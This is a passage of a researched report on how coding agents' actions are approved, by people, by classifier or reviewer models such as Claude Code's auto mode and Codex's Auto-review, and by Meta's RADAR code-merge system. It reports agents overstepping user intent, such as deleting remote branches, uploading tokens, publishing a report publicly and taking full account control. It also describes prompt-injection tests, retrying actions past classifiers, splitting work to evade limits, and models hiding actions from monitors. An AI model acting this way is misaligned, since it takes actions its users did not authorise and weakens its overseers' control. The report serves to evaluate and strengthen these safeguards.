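Filtering should also make problems more common in the reviewer's queue. Suppose five of 1,000 commands are dangerous, and a filter sends the reviewer 50 commands that include four of those five. The dangerous share rises from 0.5% to 8%, so the reviewer has more reason to read each request. The contrast between the browser game and Anthropic's experiment suggests that this would improve detection, but neither study varied only the share of dangerous commands. The reviewer would never see the fifth dangerous command,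 so somebody still needs to check a sample of what the filter lets through.

A reviewer who sees only exceptions may become less familiar with normal cases. Bainbridge suggested giving operators manual control for a short period in each shift, and *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* similarly recommends reserving a share of decisions for people to make. A shop could easily do this by having staff decide a few ordinary refunds without seeing the agent's answer.

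### Enough context and time

Giving reviewers more information does not always help them catch errors. In the browser game, players approved a command called "npm run analyze" 65% of the time. It sounds like a routine tool, but the agent's history, just above the prompt, showed that it would send data to an outside server. Players missed obviously destructive commands only 12% of the time. A prompt that describes the effect ("this will send data to an unknown server") might therefore work better than one that shows the command and leaves the reviewer to work out what it does, though the game did not test that wording.

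*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested how to present an agent's work in three studies of 12 people each. In the first, participants used an agent with a detailed log, screenshots and summaries. On a question about the price of aquarium passes, 10 of 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer. In another task, the log listed three items as added to a shopping cart when the browser showed only two, and the participant believed the log.

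The researchers then designed a display that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve. When they missed an error, they were more confident in the wrong answer than with the old display. The study had twelve participants, too few to rule out a moderate gain in accuracy. Still, a company should not treat a clearer display, or reviewers' confidence in it, as evidence that reviewers catch more errors.

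Reviewers also need time to understand what has already happened. Bainbridge noted that plant operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking control, to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has a few seconds to judge the fortieth step of an agent's task can't prepare that way. The agent can wait for the reviewer if stopping causes little disruption. Otherwise, for failures too fast for anyone to take over in time, Bainbridge proposed a reliable automatic response.

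### A limit on each reviewer's queue

If reviewers catch fewer errors as prompts accumulate, each review becomes less valuable over the day. Suppose an action has a 5% chance of being wrong, an error would lose $900, and a review costs $4. A reviewer who catches 17% of errors saves an average of $7.65 per review, which more than covers the cost. If the catch rate falls to 5%, the average saving is only $2.25, less than the review costs.

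*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends setting a capacity threshold for reviewers, with responses such as pausing low-priority agents or adding staff. Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating reviewers, training them to recognise fatigue and adding deliberate friction at important decisions. These measures fit the evidence on attention, but they are advice rather than findings. Anthropic's figure for 50 prompts does not make 50 a safe quota, because testers were already missing most dangerous commands before that point.

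A company can look for the limit of what its reviewers can handle by planting known errors in the queue and recording how many they catch at different workloads. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* also suggests replaying real past cases, after other people have established the right answers with enough time and resources. The planted errors should be rare. Bainbridge warned against artificially increasing a system's failures to keep operators alert, because the operators would stop trusting the system. Frequent fake errors would also make reviewers more watchful than usual, so the company would overestimate how many real errors they catch.

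## Can a second model replace the human approver?

In the experiment with 1,053 testers, a model blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, while people blocked 13.6%. But anyone who read those commands could see they were dangerous, and many harmful actions look ordinary. For example, deleting the user's own branch (a separate line of work in a code project) is routine, but deleting a colleague's is destructive. A model that replaces the human approver therefore has to judge what the user authorised as well as what a command does.

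Anthropic and OpenAI both offer coding agents with a built-in second model that can approve actions in place of a human. Both companies have published how that model works and how often it makes mistakes.

### Claude Code's auto mode

Anthropic keeps a log of its own agents' misbehaviour. One agent misread an instruction and deleted branches on a remote server. In other cases, agents uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster or tried to change the structure of a production database. Each time, the agent was trying to help but did more than the user wanted, which Anthropic calls overeager behaviour. The company tuned auto mode to catch such actions, along with honest mistakes about what a command will affect.

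Auto mode takes each proposed action through a fixed series of steps, which Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* sets out in their current form:

1. The user's own rules apply first. They can allow an action, forbid it or require a prompt. Auto mode suspends very broad permissions, such as one for every Python command, because they would let the most damaging commands skip the later checks.
2. Read-only actions go ahead, and so do most edits inside the project folder, which the user can review through version control. Edits to a short list of sensitive files, including the agent's own settings, still need a check.
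3. Everything else goes to the classifier, including most shell commands, web requests and calls to outside services. It first gives a one-word answer, with instructions to block if in doubt. If it allows the action, the action runs.
4. If the first answer is to block, the classifier considers the same material again, this time reasoning before it decides.
5. If it still blocks the action, the refusal goes back to the agent, which looks for a safer way to do the task.
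6. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in total, auto mode pauses and asks the user to decide.

The classifier judges actions against written rules. The first version had more than twenty, covering actions that destroy or leak data, weaken security, trust unknown code or interfere with other people's work. A company can add its own rules and list the servers and code repositories it trusts.

The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results its tools return. Anthropic removes the explanations so that the agent cannot persuade the classifier to approve an action. It removes the results because an outsider may have planted instructions in them. A separate filter scans the results before the agent reads them and adds a warning if they look suspicious.

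Anthropic tested giving the classifier different inputs. It was worse at catching overeager actions when it also read the explanations and results. When it read only the tool calls, it missed fewer overeager actions but blocked things that users had plainly requested.

This design withholds some relevant facts from the classifier. If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent picks a job number from a list, the classifier isn't shown whose job it is. Anthropic has since given the classifier a few facts from outside the conversation. For instance, before a command that could discard unsaved work, Claude Code checks for unsaved work and passes the result to the classifier.

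Agents can also delegate work to other agents. The second agent receives its instructions from the first, so every task would look like a user's request to a classifier watching only the second agent. Auto mode therefore checks the task before the first agent hands it over, and reviews everything the second agent did before its results go back to the first.

### Auto mode's error rates

Anthropic published its first results in March 2026. It measured false alarms on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees, and misses on 52 real overeager actions and 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data.

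| | Harmless actions blocked | Overeager actions missed | Data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answer only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The number of errors these rates produce depends on how common harmful actions are. Suppose 1 action in 1,000 is harmful. An agent that takes 10,000 actions would attempt 10 harmful ones, and auto mode would miss about 2 of them. It would also block about 40 of the 9,990 harmless actions, so five out of six refusals would be false alarms.

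If the first stage's answer were final, auto mode would miss only about 1 harmful action but block about 850 harmless ones. The second stage prevents around 800 false alarms for each extra harmful action it lets through. That is a good trade if the worst likely outcome is an hour of lost work, but probably a bad one if the agent could delete a production database.

The 17% figure is uncertain because it comes from only 52 actions. The true miss rate for actions of this kind could plausibly be from 8% to 30%. Anthropic found these actions in sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later, so the test set leaves out any that nobody noticed.

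In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, if a user asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (pull request), the classifier might treat this as permission to overwrite the branch's history. It might also treat approval of one action as approval of later, similar ones. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

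### Codex's Auto-review

OpenAI's version relies more on the sandbox. A second model reviews only Codex's requests to do something outside it. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, illustrate the process with 10,000 actions from use inside OpenAI:

| Outcome | Actions |
|---|---|
| Stayed in the sandbox, no review | 9,280 |
| Reviewed and approved | 713 |
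| Refused, agent continued in a safer way | 4 |
| Refused, agent stopped to ask the user | 3 |

With manual approval, Codex would have interrupted users 720 times instead of three. The proportions depend on the work and on how a company sets up the sandbox.

The reviewer is a Codex agent. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, it reads the user's messages, the main agent's visible updates, and relevant tool calls and their results, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. It can look up missing facts without changing anything, though it rarely does. The reviewer can therefore find out who owns a job before the agent cancels it, but it also reads text from outsiders that auto mode's classifier never sees.

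Trębacz and colleagues report that Auto-review caught 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions. In tests with planted instructions, it caught 99.3% of the three main kinds of attack, and 90.2% when the researchers also included destructive deletions and data tampering. They thought many of the additional actions it missed were not serious enough to block.

The tests are too different to rank OpenAI's product, which missed 9.7% of overeager actions, against Anthropic's auto mode, which missed 17%. OpenAI wrote its cases for the test, while Anthropic used actions that its agents had actually attempted.

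Auto-review also approved 99.1% of a sample of requests that users had approved. Its false-alarm rate would be 0.9% if the users had always been right. But people approve many dangerous commands, so some of its refusals may have been correct and some of its approvals may have been mistakes.

Similarly, the seven refusals in the 10,000-action example do not show how many harmful actions got through. If 10 of the actions were harmful, as assumed earlier, the reviewer stopped at most seven. The sandbox would have had to limit the damage from any others that stayed inside it.

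### What happens after a refusal

A low false-alarm rate can still interrupt many long tasks. At auto mode's rate of 0.4%, a task with 200 harmless actions has a 55% chance of at least one false alarm, if the errors are independent. If every refusal ended the session, false alarms would end more than half of such tasks. If every refusal went to a person, nobody could count on a long task running overnight unattended.

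Most false alarms cause little disruption if the agent can try another way. If auto mode wrongly stops the agent from downloading a file, the agent can look for a local copy or use a source the company trusts. Anthropic estimates that a false alarm usually leads to one retry. In OpenAI's internal use, Codex found an acceptable alternative after more than half of refusals.

*Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a set of customer accounts published by Anthropic, describes a different design, which an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro built before auto mode existed. The tool used a small model to approve routine actions and sent the rest to a person on Slack. The model approved about 90% of actions, so a person still had to decide on about one in ten. The engineer abandoned the tool when auto mode came out.

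Allowing retries is dangerous because an agent may keep attempting the same harmful action. If auto mode misses 17% of harmful actions and each attempt is independent, an agent has a 43% chance of getting at least one past the classifier in three tries. In practice the attempts would probably be similar, so the classifier might catch all of them or miss all of them.

Both companies try to limit this risk. Anthropic tells the agent to find a safer path and not to work around the refusal. OpenAI forbids the agent from pursuing the same outcome indirectly. Codex stops the agent after three refusals in a row, or after 10 refusals in the last 50 reviews. The second limit can stop an agent that mixes forbidden requests with acceptable ones.

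In Codex, a user who disagrees with a refusal can approve a single retry of that exact action, which keeps the approval from becoming general permission. The reviewer checks the action again and can still refuse it.

These limits bring in a person only if someone is there to answer. Auto mode originally ended the session after too many refusals if Claude Code was running without a user present. In the later version that Anthropic describes, the blocked action does not run, but the agent keeps working. A company that runs agents overnight should therefore check its logs for repeated refusals.

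### When a request is vague

Auto mode does much worse when users do not make clear what they are authorising. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code on 128 tasks with a clear goal but an unclear scope. In one task that later researchers describe, the user asks the agent to delete old experiment files without saying whose. The benchmark's answer key allows the agent to delete only the user's own files.

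The agent took 253 actions that changed something, and 81% of the unauthorised ones went through. One reason is that 36.8% of the 253 were edits inside the project folder, which auto mode allows without a check. When a command-line tool was missing, the agent often edited a file to get the same result. Among the 160 actions the classifier did check, it missed 70.3% of the unauthorised ones and blocked 31.9% of the authorised ones.

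Ji and colleagues do not think this contradicts Anthropic's 17%, because they made their tasks deliberately ambiguous. Their results show that a miss rate measured on one kind of work may not apply to another.

In November 2026, *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* tested newer versions of Claude Code and Codex, and also Qwen Code, on the same tasks. Claude Code's checker approved 54% of unauthorised actions, Codex's 93% and Qwen Code's 80%. None of the three blocked unauthorised actions significantly more often than authorised ones.

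In the study, 132 of the 143 unauthorised actions broke rules that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the tools had returned. A second model could only guess at such rules. The person who wrote the request would know what they meant, which gives them an advantage over any model as an approver, provided they read the approval prompt.

The researchers then added a sentence to each request stating what the agent could change, such as files in the development area that belonged to the user and to a particular component. They had the checkers judge the same actions again, with and without the new sentence.

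| Checker | Misses, original request | Misses, scope stated | False alarms, original request | False alarms, scope stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Stating the scope reduced both kinds of error, whereas making a checker stricter or more lenient usually reduces one and increases the other. It also changed what the agents tried to do, and none proposed an unauthorised action in 384 reruns with the scope stated.

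The checkers were not consistent either. Claude Code's classifier judged the same 24 unauthorised actions three times under the original requests and approved 13, 10 and 16 of them.

Using a stronger model as the checker did not solve the problem. Codex's misses rose from 77 to 82 out of 84, and Qwen Code's from 25 to 26 out of 35. Claude Code's misses fell from 10 to 1 out of 24, but only because the stronger model refused to answer at the second stage and Claude Code treats a missing answer as a block. On a separate set of 224 authorised actions, false alarms rose from 23 to 134.

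In a common test that used several models as checkers, stating the scope reduced misses from 58% to 9%, and also showing the checkers the tool results reduced them to 2%. Without a stated scope, the tool results did not reduce misses overall. For example, a result showing that a file belongs to a colleague doesn't help if nobody has specified that colleagues' files are off limits.

Checkers sometimes approved an action even after noticing the problem. Codex's reviewer rates how well the user has authorised an action separately from how risky it is. In one run with the scope stated, it approved 16 of the 30 unauthorised actions that it had rated as poorly authorised but only medium risk. In its explanations, it usually mentioned that the action was reversible or small. A company that wants authorisation to be a firm requirement has to prevent a low risk rating from overriding it.

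These results probably overstate how much clear instructions would help in practice. The researchers took the added sentences from the answer key, so the sentences were always correct and complete, which users' instructions often are not. In addition, all the unauthorised actions came from one benchmark.

Anthropic now defines consent narrowly. Asking Claude to "clean up the repo" does not authorise it to overwrite a branch's history, but telling it to "force-push this branch" does. Specific consent can lift most blocks, except the one on sending secrets out. The first version of auto mode had a similar rule about vague requests and still made these mistakes, so a clear definition does not ensure that the model applies it.

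A user can also set limits in conversation, for example by saying "don't push". The classifier then blocks matching actions, but it relies on finding that message each time it checks an action. Anthropic warns that the limit can disappear when Claude Code shortens a long conversation to save space. A permission rule is safer because it does not depend on the conversation.

The same applies to the shop's refund agent. If a supervisor writes "sort out this customer's problem", a second model has little basis for judging whether a $900 refund is acceptable. If the supervisor instead writes "Refund the kettle on this order, up to $40, to the original card", the second model can check the item, amount and destination. The shop could put such limits in a standing policy so that employees don't have to write them out each time.

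### Evidence since auto mode became the default

Anthropic released auto mode as an optional preview in March 2026 and made it the default for individual and small-team plans on 14 August. The latest edition of Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* lists it as the starting mode for all interactive sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor. According to OpenAI, a person is still the default reviewer in Codex, and users have to turn on Auto-review.

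Anthropic describes three actions that auto mode stopped within the company:

- Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead.
- During a long session, Claude tried to shut down processes across about 2,000 units of a computing cluster. It had also queued deletions that would have interrupted training on hundreds of GPUs.
- An employee asked for read-only access to billing data, and Claude chose a role with full control of the cloud account.

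In each case, Claude then found a safer method or asked the user. These examples show that the classifier can prevent serious mistakes, but Anthropic chose them, and they don't show how often the classifier misses such mistakes. The billing request may have been easier to judge because the user had specified read-only access.

Among sessions flagged by its safety systems, Anthropic reports serious unrequested harm in 2.4% of those in auto mode and 6.3% of those with manual approval. The comparison is hard to interpret because it leaves out unflagged sessions, and Anthropic does not give the share of sessions flagged in each mode. If the systems flagged 1% of auto-mode sessions and 0.3% of manual ones, the ranking would reverse, with about 24 harmful flagged sessions per 100,000 sessions in auto mode and 19 per 100,000 with manual approval.

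Users also chose their own mode. They may prefer manual approval for production systems, which would make manual approval look worse than it is. But auto-mode sessions can run longer and so have more chances to cause harm, which would make auto mode look worse.

Apollo Research, an outside tester, also attacked the classifier by adding synthetic attacks to records of real coding work. Anthropic used some of the results to strengthen auto mode, and the miss rate across all the attacks fell from 12% to 7%. The improvement seems to extend to attacks that Anthropic had never seen. Of these, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old version had caught.

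Anthropic also paid Trajectory Labs, an outside company, to compare auto mode with Auto-review. Trajectory Labs ran 72 scenarios with planted instructions, ten times each, on the versions available in July 2026.

| Agent | Attacks that succeeded with the checker | Attacks that succeeded without safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, with three recent Claude models | 0% | 0.09% on average |
| Codex, with GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.83% | 19.03% |

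Even without auto mode, the Claude models resisted nearly every attack, so the test provides very little evidence of how much auto mode helps. It provides more evidence about Auto-review, which cut the attacks' success rate by about two-thirds.

None of the 720 attempts succeeded, but if repeated attempts at the same scenario usually end the same way, the result is closer to zero successes in 72 independent attempts, which is consistent with a true success rate of up to about 4%. The testers also used their own browser connection in both products, so they did not test the protections in each company's browser tools.

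OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review about a week before Anthropic published the comparison, and Anthropic acknowledges that this could change the results. The November test of vague requests used a newer version of Codex, but it did not measure how well Codex resisted attacks. Willison, who had predicted a security disaster involving coding agents in 2026, hoped that Anthropic had solved the problem but wanted more independent confirmation.

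### Work that still needs a person

Neither company presents its checker as a guarantee. Anthropic advises against using auto mode in place of review for sensitive operations, such as high-stakes production changes. Trębacz and colleagues report that testers misled Auto-review into approving commands it should have refused, and they do not expect such a system to ever provide firm guarantees.

Auto-review also provides little protection against a model that deliberately hides what it is doing. Such a model could make a harmful request look harmless, or do damage inside the sandbox, which the reviewer does not check. Trębacz and colleagues recommend additional monitoring, including of the model's reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that recent models more often evaded a monitor that saw only their actions.

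Some of auto mode's most enthusiastic users still review certain work themselves. Vorwerck quotes an engineer at the payroll company Gusto who checks each tool call by hand when working on production infrastructure. The Nuro engineer uses auto mode for all his coding, but reads Claude's comments on colleagues' code before they go out. A manager at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, set auto mode not to approve emails or Slack messages. Anthropic selected these success stories, but the exceptions are informative because they match the earlier tests of consequence.

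A company can make these exceptions and still use auto mode for everything else. Anthropic lets users write a rule that always requires a person's approval for a particular command, whatever the classifier would decide. However, a rule for commands that begin with "git push" will not match a push written in another form. To block an action entirely, Anthropic recommends a rule that applies before the classifier runs, set by an administrator so that users cannot override it.

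## When may code be merged without a human reviewer?

Coding agents usually submit their work as pull requests, and most software companies have had a second engineer read each one before merging it. Meta, which calls a pull request a diff, told its engineers that "every diff must be reviewed, without exception" (Meta, 2022). By 2026, Meta had merged more than 330,000 diffs on an automated system's approval.

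The main reason for merging code without a human reviewer is the volume of code. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that diffs per developer rose 51% in a year and attributes more than 80% of that growth to agents. The average number of significant lines in the diffs that people merged also rose, by 105.9%. If both figures described the same diffs, each developer would be producing about three times as much code for colleagues to read. The share of diffs that reviewers got to within 24 hours fell, and some large groups had thousands waiting.

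*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar strain on reviewers at a mid-sized software company, using records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests. In June 2025, the company's technology chief set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer with AI. By April 2026, the company produced 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but had only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer's load had doubled.

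The share of pull requests that any person reviewed then fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. Meanwhile, the share with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved twice as many as before without comment. A reviewer can read a change carefully and approve it without comment, but a company deciding whether software can approve changes should compare the software's reviews with those that busy people actually give.

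### How a change passes through Meta's system

Meta's system, RADAR (Risk Aware Diff Auto Review), first sorts changes by who or what wrote them, because different requirements apply to each source.

| Source of the change | Model reads each change | Usual risk threshold | What Meta checks about the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program that makes the same fixed edit everywhere | No | None | People approve the program once |
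| Program that uses a language model to make bulk edits | Yes | P20 | People vet its configuration |
| RACER, Meta's coding agent, following a runbook | Yes | P20, or P50 if trusted | 60-day record of that runbook |
| Human engineer | Yes | P5 | Role, experience and on-call duties |

A runbook is a saved set of instructions for one kind of change. Suppose RACER follows a runbook for removing dead code, meaning code that nothing uses any more. RACER finds an old discount function, deletes it in a sandbox, runs the tests and submits a diff.

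RADAR checks the runbook's record before it considers the diff. Over the past 60 days, the runbook must have caused no production incidents, and people must have reverted or rejected few of its changes. It also needs enough merged changes to make the record meaningful, although Adams and colleagues do not publish the exact limits. Two runbooks that make identical edits can therefore get different treatment. A low rejection rate becomes less informative once most of a runbook's changes merge automatically, because few people are left to reject them.

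The next check prevents RADAR from ever approving changes to open-source code, changes that need additional reviews, or changes to code covered by the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a US law on financial reporting. If the same runbook found an equally useless function in the software that prepares Meta's audited accounts, the resulting diff would go to a person, however safe it looked. A good risk score cannot override this exclusion because the exclusion is based on how serious a mistake would be.

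The discount function is not in an excluded area, so RADAR checks its Diff Risk Score, an estimate of how likely the change is to cause a production incident. If the score is low enough, a language model reviews the code. It can approve the diff only if every edit is in a safe category (such as formatting, added tests, or the removal of dead code), it finds no sign of risk (such as a bug, a security hole, or a large structural change), and it rates its confidence at 8 out of 10 or higher.

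Models' confidence ratings are often inflated, so a minimum rating of 8 out of 10 would be weak protection on its own. It is one of many conditions, and any sign of risk overrides it. Adams and colleagues do not report how often changes rated 8 or higher turn out to be faulty.

If the diff passes, it merges after a set period in which a person can still reject it. A daily cap of between 10 and 2,000 diffs per runbook limits the damage a faulty runbook can do before somebody notices. For instance, the discount function might not be dead, because a configuration file could still call it by name. Engineers could then restore it from version control, but undoing 2,000 such mistakes would take a long day.

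An engineer's own diff can merge immediately if it passes the first round of checks, with a human review afterwards. RADAR then applies stricter criteria to decide whether to waive that later review too. The engineer can always wait for a human review before merging instead.

### What the risk thresholds mean

The Diff Risk Score comes from a language model that Meta trained on its own past code changes. Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues explain in *Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale* that each training example ended in a 1 if the change had caused an incident and a 0 if it had not. The score for a new change is the probability the model assigns to a 1. It is therefore a prediction learned from real outcomes, unlike a model's opinion of its own work.

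Meta first used the score to relax code freezes, which had stopped engineers from merging changes during periods such as the holiday shopping season. Meta (2025) reports that during one partner event in 2024, engineers merged more than 10,000 changes that a freeze would have held back, with minimal effect on production.

RADAR expresses its thresholds as percentiles. P5 admits only the 5% of changes with the lowest scores, P20 the lowest 20% and P50 the lowest half. A score at the 30th percentile would let the dead-code removal pass if it came from a trusted runbook with a P50 threshold. It would go to a person if it came from a newer runbook or an engineer had written it by hand.

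Meta is stricter with its engineers than with its agents. This makes sense because a runbook makes one narrow kind of change again and again, so its record is a reasonable guide to its next diff. An engineer's record is a weaker guide, since someone who fixed a typo yesterday may rewrite the login system today.

A percentile ranks a change's risk against that of other changes but doesn't measure the risk itself. P50 admits the safer half of all changes whether that half causes one incident per thousand changes or one per million. If agents began writing riskier code across the company, half of it could still qualify unless Meta kept the cutoff score fixed. Each part of the company can also set its own thresholds. One has effectively switched off the score for automated changes and relies on the model reviewer.

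*Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* (Abreu, Murali and colleagues, 2024) measures how well such scores identify dangerous changes. It ranks past changes by risk and counts how many incidents Meta would have avoided by blocking the riskiest ones. The last column below shows the older model's results multiplied by the improvement the paper reports for the language model.

| Riskiest changes blocked | Incidents caught, older statistical model | Incidents caught, language model |
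|---|---|---|
| 5% | 18.7% | about 26% |
| 10% | 27.9% | about 42% |
| 50% | 84.6% | about 89% |

The score is therefore much better than chance, but even with the better model, the half of changes that P50 would admit caused about one in nine incidents.

### Meta's results, and what selection explains

Adams and colleagues report that RADAR reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720 of them. The merged changes were reverted at one-third the rate of other changes and caused production incidents at one-fiftieth the rate. Domain experts who examined the incidents seem to have concluded that a human reviewer would not have caught any of them, though the footnote on their conclusion is oddly worded.

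Meta chose low-risk changes for RADAR, so these ratios do not show that it reviews code better than people do. Suppose engineers revert 1% of simple changes and 3% of difficult ones, no matter who reviewed them. If software approves all the simple changes and people review all the difficult ones, the changes approved by software will have one-third the revert rate of the others, even though its reviews made no difference.

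The 2024 figures give some idea of the size of this effect on incidents. The safer half of changes caused only 11% to 15% of incidents, so its incident rate was about one-eighth to one-fifth of the riskier half's. People had reviewed the changes in both halves, so automated approval cannot explain the difference. RADAR also avoids sensitive code and favours simple edits, which should lower its incident rate further. These choices might explain all or only part of the gap between one-eighth and one-fiftieth.

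Adams and colleagues also calculate both rates over all the changes RADAR reviewed, including 203,570 that it did not merge. A change that never merges cannot cause an incident or need reverting, so counting such changes lowers both rates. If all the reverts and incidents came from changes RADAR merged, and the comparison group contains only merged changes, RADAR's revert rate would be a little over half that of other changes, and its incident rate about one thirty-first. The correction would be smaller if people later merged many of the changes RADAR had passed to them.

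Meta also relaxed a risk threshold from the 25th to the 50th percentile, after which RADAR approved 60.31% of eligible changes. Adams and colleagues conclude that the extra approvals did not make production less safe. However, they give only one revert rate and one incident rate for all 535,290 changes, so a reader cannot tell whether the newly admitted changes failed more often than the rest. They also did not assign changes at random, and they acknowledge that other rules and models may have changed at the same time.

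In a randomised trial at Meta, Paraspatki and colleagues took more than 15,000 changes from the riskiest 5% and gave some of them an extra recommended reviewer and a warning before merging. The share whose final version was no longer high-risk rose by 9.56%, while review time rose by only 0.45%. The trial measured success by Meta's own risk score rather than actual incidents, but the random assignment makes it much easier to attribute the improvement to the extra reviewer and warning. Meta could run a similar trial of RADAR by sending human reviewers a random sample of the changes RADAR would otherwise approve.

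The time savings are hard to interpret too. Adams and colleagues report that RADAR reduced the median time to close a diff by "over 330%", but no duration can fall by more than 100%. They may mean that diffs reviewed by people took 330% longer, which would be a reduction of about 77%. They also report a 35% reduction in the time diffs spent waiting for and undergoing review.

The results support the claim that Meta merged hundreds of thousands of carefully chosen changes without human review and with relatively few known failures. Adams and colleagues publish ratios but not the underlying rates, so another company cannot use the ratios to calculate whether skipping review would be worth the risk.

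### Rules at three smaller companies

Three companies have each published rules for letting AI approve pull requests: Intercom, which makes customer-service software; Ona, which sells a platform for coding agents; and Customer.io, which makes marketing software. The table draws on Intercom's *AI is approving our pull requests*, Stark's *How auto-approving low-risk PRs with AI cut our lead time by 74%* (2026), and Bates's *How we taught AI to approve pull requests (not just review them)*.

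| | Intercom | Ona | Customer.io |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI cannot approve | Large, complex or broad changes | 1,000 lines or more, or any change to listed sensitive areas | Architecture, infrastructure and breaking changes |
| Share AI approves | Over 19% | Not published | Over 60% |
| Reported speed | Approval 6 to 16 times faster in a pilot, at the 75th percentile | Median lead time down from 4.1 to 1.1 hours | Median merge time down from 3.5 hours to 33 minutes |
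| Reported failures | No reverts in a pilot of over 100 | Not published | No production incidents in over 500 |

Ona's sensitive areas are database migrations, shared data formats, infrastructure, logins and permissions, and audit logs or monitoring. An automated check applies the list, so engineers cannot label their own changes as low-risk. To find its criteria, Ona spent two weeks looking for pull requests where the human reviewer had added nothing but approval. This is a sensible way to find reviews that people will not miss, but it shows only what reviewers did. If they had been overlooking a certain kind of bug, it would also get through under the new policy.

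A person still merges every pull request at Ona, and Stark calls this authority the "trust anchor" of the system. Stark says pull requests merge faster because authors now get approval while the work is fresh in their minds and merge immediately. Merging makes someone accountable, but the AI's review is the only independent check on the code.

Customer.io rates a change's complexity separately from the evidence that it is safe. Its system first measures how much the change touches, then raises the rating if the change affects a risky area such as encryption. After that, it considers evidence such as tests and rollback plans. Good tests can qualify a complex change for automatic approval, but no amount of testing can qualify a critical one. Osmani argues that strong tests and a clean way to reverse a change can justify autonomy even in a payment system, which would lead to a looser rule.

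In an example from Bates, a developer wrote a job to find inactive users and passed an existing data object to an outside service. The job needed only an ID, an activity count and a date, but the object also contained names and email addresses, which the service would have stored. The code compiled and its tests passed. The AI reviewer traced where the data went, reported a privacy violation and escalated it to a person.

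Intercom divides the review among several agents, which check things like logic, safety and whether the code matches its description. Its agent refuses large changes and asks for smaller ones, which are easier to understand and undo. Ona's engineers also began writing smaller changes once the rules rewarded it. But an engineer could divide one big redesign into ten small pull requests that each qualify for automatic approval, and then nobody would review the redesign as a whole. An agent can exceed a spending limit in the same way, by issuing many small refunds.

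The companies' shares of 19% and over 60% are weak evidence of which system is safer, since they depend on the mix of work as well as the rules. Their safety results are also limited. Intercom reports that people reverted 0.53% of AI-written changes to its backend. If that were the true rate for the pilot, there would be a 59% chance of seeing no reverts in 100 pull requests. Customer.io's speed comparison has the same selection problem as Meta's, because it compares pull requests simple enough for AI to approve with all pull requests from before the system existed.

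All three companies are also reporting on themselves, and Ona sells the tool it describes. A company whose trial went badly would have less reason to write about it. The accounts are useful examples of workable rules, but Ona's gives almost no evidence about safety.

### What a revert rate can hide

People at Intercom reverted 0.53% of AI-written backend changes and 5.39% of human-written ones, and the gap on the frontend was similar. These figures compare code by who wrote it, so they cannot show whether an AI or a person should approve it. Agents are also involved in over 93% of Intercom's pull requests, so the few that people still write alone may be unusually difficult or urgent.

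He and colleagues warn that the label marking a pull request as AI-written may go disproportionately to safer changes. A revert rate is also ambiguous. Undoing a change takes its own pull request, so the rate could count pull requests that were later reverted or pull requests that are themselves reverts. In their data, AI-written pull requests were 6.7 percentage points less likely to be reverts after the company set its goal. If engineers usually write reverts by hand, that figure mostly reflects who wrote the reverts, not who wrote the faulty code. Intercom does not explain how it counted reverts.

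Smaller pull requests can also lower the revert rate without reducing the number of mistakes. If a team splits one change into three pull requests and later reverts one, its revert rate is a third of what it would have been if the team had submitted and reverted the change as a single pull request.

Company-wide revert rates avoid some of these problems because they do not depend on labels. In the company that He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests that were reverts fell slightly even as human review declined. After an AI-written change, authors were no more likely to write a bug fix than a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that both measures miss many defects and any long-term decline.

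Revert rates leave out some failures, partly because engineers often repair a fault without reverting the change that caused it. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in Intel's librealsense project. GitHub Copilot replaced a number with a named constant without defining it, so the program crashed when it reached that line. Three weeks later, a maintainer added the missing definition, so the project's revert rate would not include this failure.

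### What else code review is for

Finding bugs is only one purpose of code review. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) lists others, including improving code that already works, spreading knowledge, keeping a team aware of changes and sharing ownership of the code. An engineer who reviews a colleague's payment code learns enough to repair it when the colleague is on holiday. If software approves the change instead, the revert rate may stay the same, but the team may have only one person who understands the code, or nobody if an agent wrote it.

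Newman and colleagues interviewed 24 developers at a large software company and surveyed 2,590. Of the 322 who answered questions about how AI had changed review, 71% said they now focused more on things like design and intent (14% disagreed). Some 56% said they put more effort into checking that a change solved the right problem, and 44% said code authors discussed designs with them in advance less than before (20% disagreed).

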